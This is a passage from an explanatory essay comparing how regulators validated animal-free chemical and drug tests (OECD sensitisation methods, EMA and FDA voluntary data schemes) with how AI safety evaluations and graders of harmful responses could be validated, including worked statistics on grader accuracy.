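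Some of the apparent misses were therefore probably correct results. But only 12 oily chemicals had firm human classifications, six of them as sensitisers, so the experts couldn't tell how often the new methods missed real sensitisers. ITSv1 and ITSv2 still treat a negative result for an oily chemical as inconclusive, which is a sensible compromise while it's unclear whether the old test or the new methods are right about these chemicals.

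### How regulators used the comparison

The OECD concluded that its three rules identified sensitisers at least as well as the mouse test, and its members endorsed the guideline in April 2021. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *‘Important milestone’* (2021) reported that the European Chemicals Agency published advice that October on using the guideline under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Companies can use the new methods for much of the work that once needed mice, although inconclusive results need more evidence. The OECD also kept the mouse test and updated its guideline in 2026.

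This overlap run used mostly old records. The experts compared new methods with existing mouse and human results, so they didn't need new animal experiments. They agreed a framework for the evaluation but changed one of the methods during it. On their advice, ITSv1 and ITSv2 now class a chemical as a strong sensitiser at 6 points instead of 7. If the experts chose the new cut-off using the reference chemicals, the published results for strong sensitisers are somewhat too favourable.

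The choice of reference chemicals also affected the results. Strict criteria left only 33 chemicals that the mouse test had clearly found harmless. Looser criteria would have markedly lowered the new methods' success rates on harmless chemicals. The experts analyzed the effect of looser criteria after agreeing on the strict ones, so they are less likely to have chosen the strict criteria to get better results.

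### The safe harbour for trial data

EMA wanted to see how new methods performed on new medicines, which rarely have decades of old results to draw on. Under its "safe harbour", a company applying to sell a medicine could submit data from a new method alongside the usual animal data. Under the terms in EMA's *Regulatory acceptance of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to reduce animal use testing*, the agency evaluates the new data separately, does not use them in its decision on the medicine, and imposes no regulatory penalty even if they conflict with the animal results. This is close to a shadow test, except that the regulated company decides whether to take part.

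The European Coalition to End Animal Experiments opposed the idea. It argued that researchers could usually validate methods with existing data, and that waiting for EMA to review enough medicines would delay better tests and lead to more animal use. It also asked who would decide when the double testing could stop, and by what criteria. In its published replies, EMA said it had removed the term "safe harbour" from the guideline but kept the arrangement for individual cases. EMA didn't set a general end date, so the coalition's last question remains open.

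Few companies, if any, took up the offer. By December 2025, EMA had seen no such data in applications to sell medicines, according to *Reframing the voluntary data submission to foster regulatory acceptance of NAMs* (Ponzano, 2025). Some companies feared that the data would count against them despite the promise. A method could also be out of date by the time a medicine was ready for approval. EMA struggled to write acceptance criteria without the data, and companies had little reason to submit any until those criteria existed.

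In September 2026, EMA changed the arrangement with a pilot, described in *New approach methodologies to replace and reduce animal testing*. Companies, laboratories and others can submit data outside any application to sell a medicine and receive non-binding advice in return. Applications to join the pilot should stay open until September 2027. EMA promises in *Information about the Voluntary Data Submission pilot* (2026) to publish a report on the lessons while keeping confidential data private. Separating the data from any pending decision addresses the companies' main fear more directly than a promise to ignore the data.

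Starting in 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried something similar with genetic data. It gave the voluntary submissions to a separate review group so that the data would not influence its other reviews. The FDA aimed for 20 submissions a year and took some time to get near that number, according to Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission*. When the agency later moved to close the programme, Pink Sheet wrote that it had never been hugely popular but had served its purpose. A low number of submissions may therefore be tolerable if reviewers learn enough from them.

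A regulator that promises not to use data may learn of a danger it has agreed not to act on. Pink Sheet's *Pharmacogenetic Data Will Have “Safe Harbor,” CDER’s Galson Says* reports an FDA official's assurance that data suggesting a product was risky would not affect regulatory decisions.

The best argument for such a promise is that an alarm from an unproven method is weak evidence. Suppose 5% of medicines have a hidden danger, and a new method detects 90% of those but also flags 20% of the others. Among 1,000 medicines, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 190 safe ones, so only 19% of its alarms would be real. Rejecting every flagged medicine would be a mistake, but a one-in-five chance of serious harm is too high to ignore. The regulator could leave the trial result out of its decision and still ask for a follow-up with an accepted method. The terms would have to mention this possibility,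 and companies might then submit even less.

The defence is weaker for AI. A cell test only predicts harm, so a positive result is only as reliable as the method. But an expert can confirm that a model's response is dangerous by reading it, even if the new test proves useless. An AI regulator that promises to ignore trial scores should therefore make an exception for such responses, as a company's own decision rule should.

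### What could play the part of human data for AI

For a test of harmful responses, the nearest equivalent is the blind expert readings that a good decision rule already requires. For a test of dangerous capabilities, it could be a controlled trial of whether the model's help makes people better at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Either kind of test can also be compared with the model's behaviour after release, as in OpenAI's simulation study, but that evidence comes too late for the first decision about the model.

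Evaluators need enough harmless cases as well as harmful ones. If a grader correctly clears 80% of harmless responses, a sample of 11 harmless responses gives a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 60 responses, which experts can label in a day or two. Getting enough cases is much harder when each case is a whole model, because nobody knows the true safety of 60 models.

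The experts also need to be allowed to answer "unclear", as the OECD's experts did for 38 chemicals. Evaluators should report how many unclear cases they leave out and how each test handles them, since a test could do well on the clear cases and badly on the unclear ones.

When there are no expert labels at all, three graders can provide a rough estimate of one another's accuracy. Suppose they make independent mistakes, equally often on harmful and harmless responses, and each is right more than half the time. If q₁ is the first grader's accuracy and a₁₂ is how often graders 1 and 2 agree, then:

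2q₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

If graders 1 and 2 agree on 78% of responses, 1 and 3 on 71%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the first grader's estimated accuracy is 85%. But AI graders often learn from similar data and may share mistakes, much as the allergy software seems to have learned some of the mouse test's mistakes. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rates and can make all three graders look more accurate than they are. Evaluators might detect this by having experts label even a hundred randomly chosen responses.
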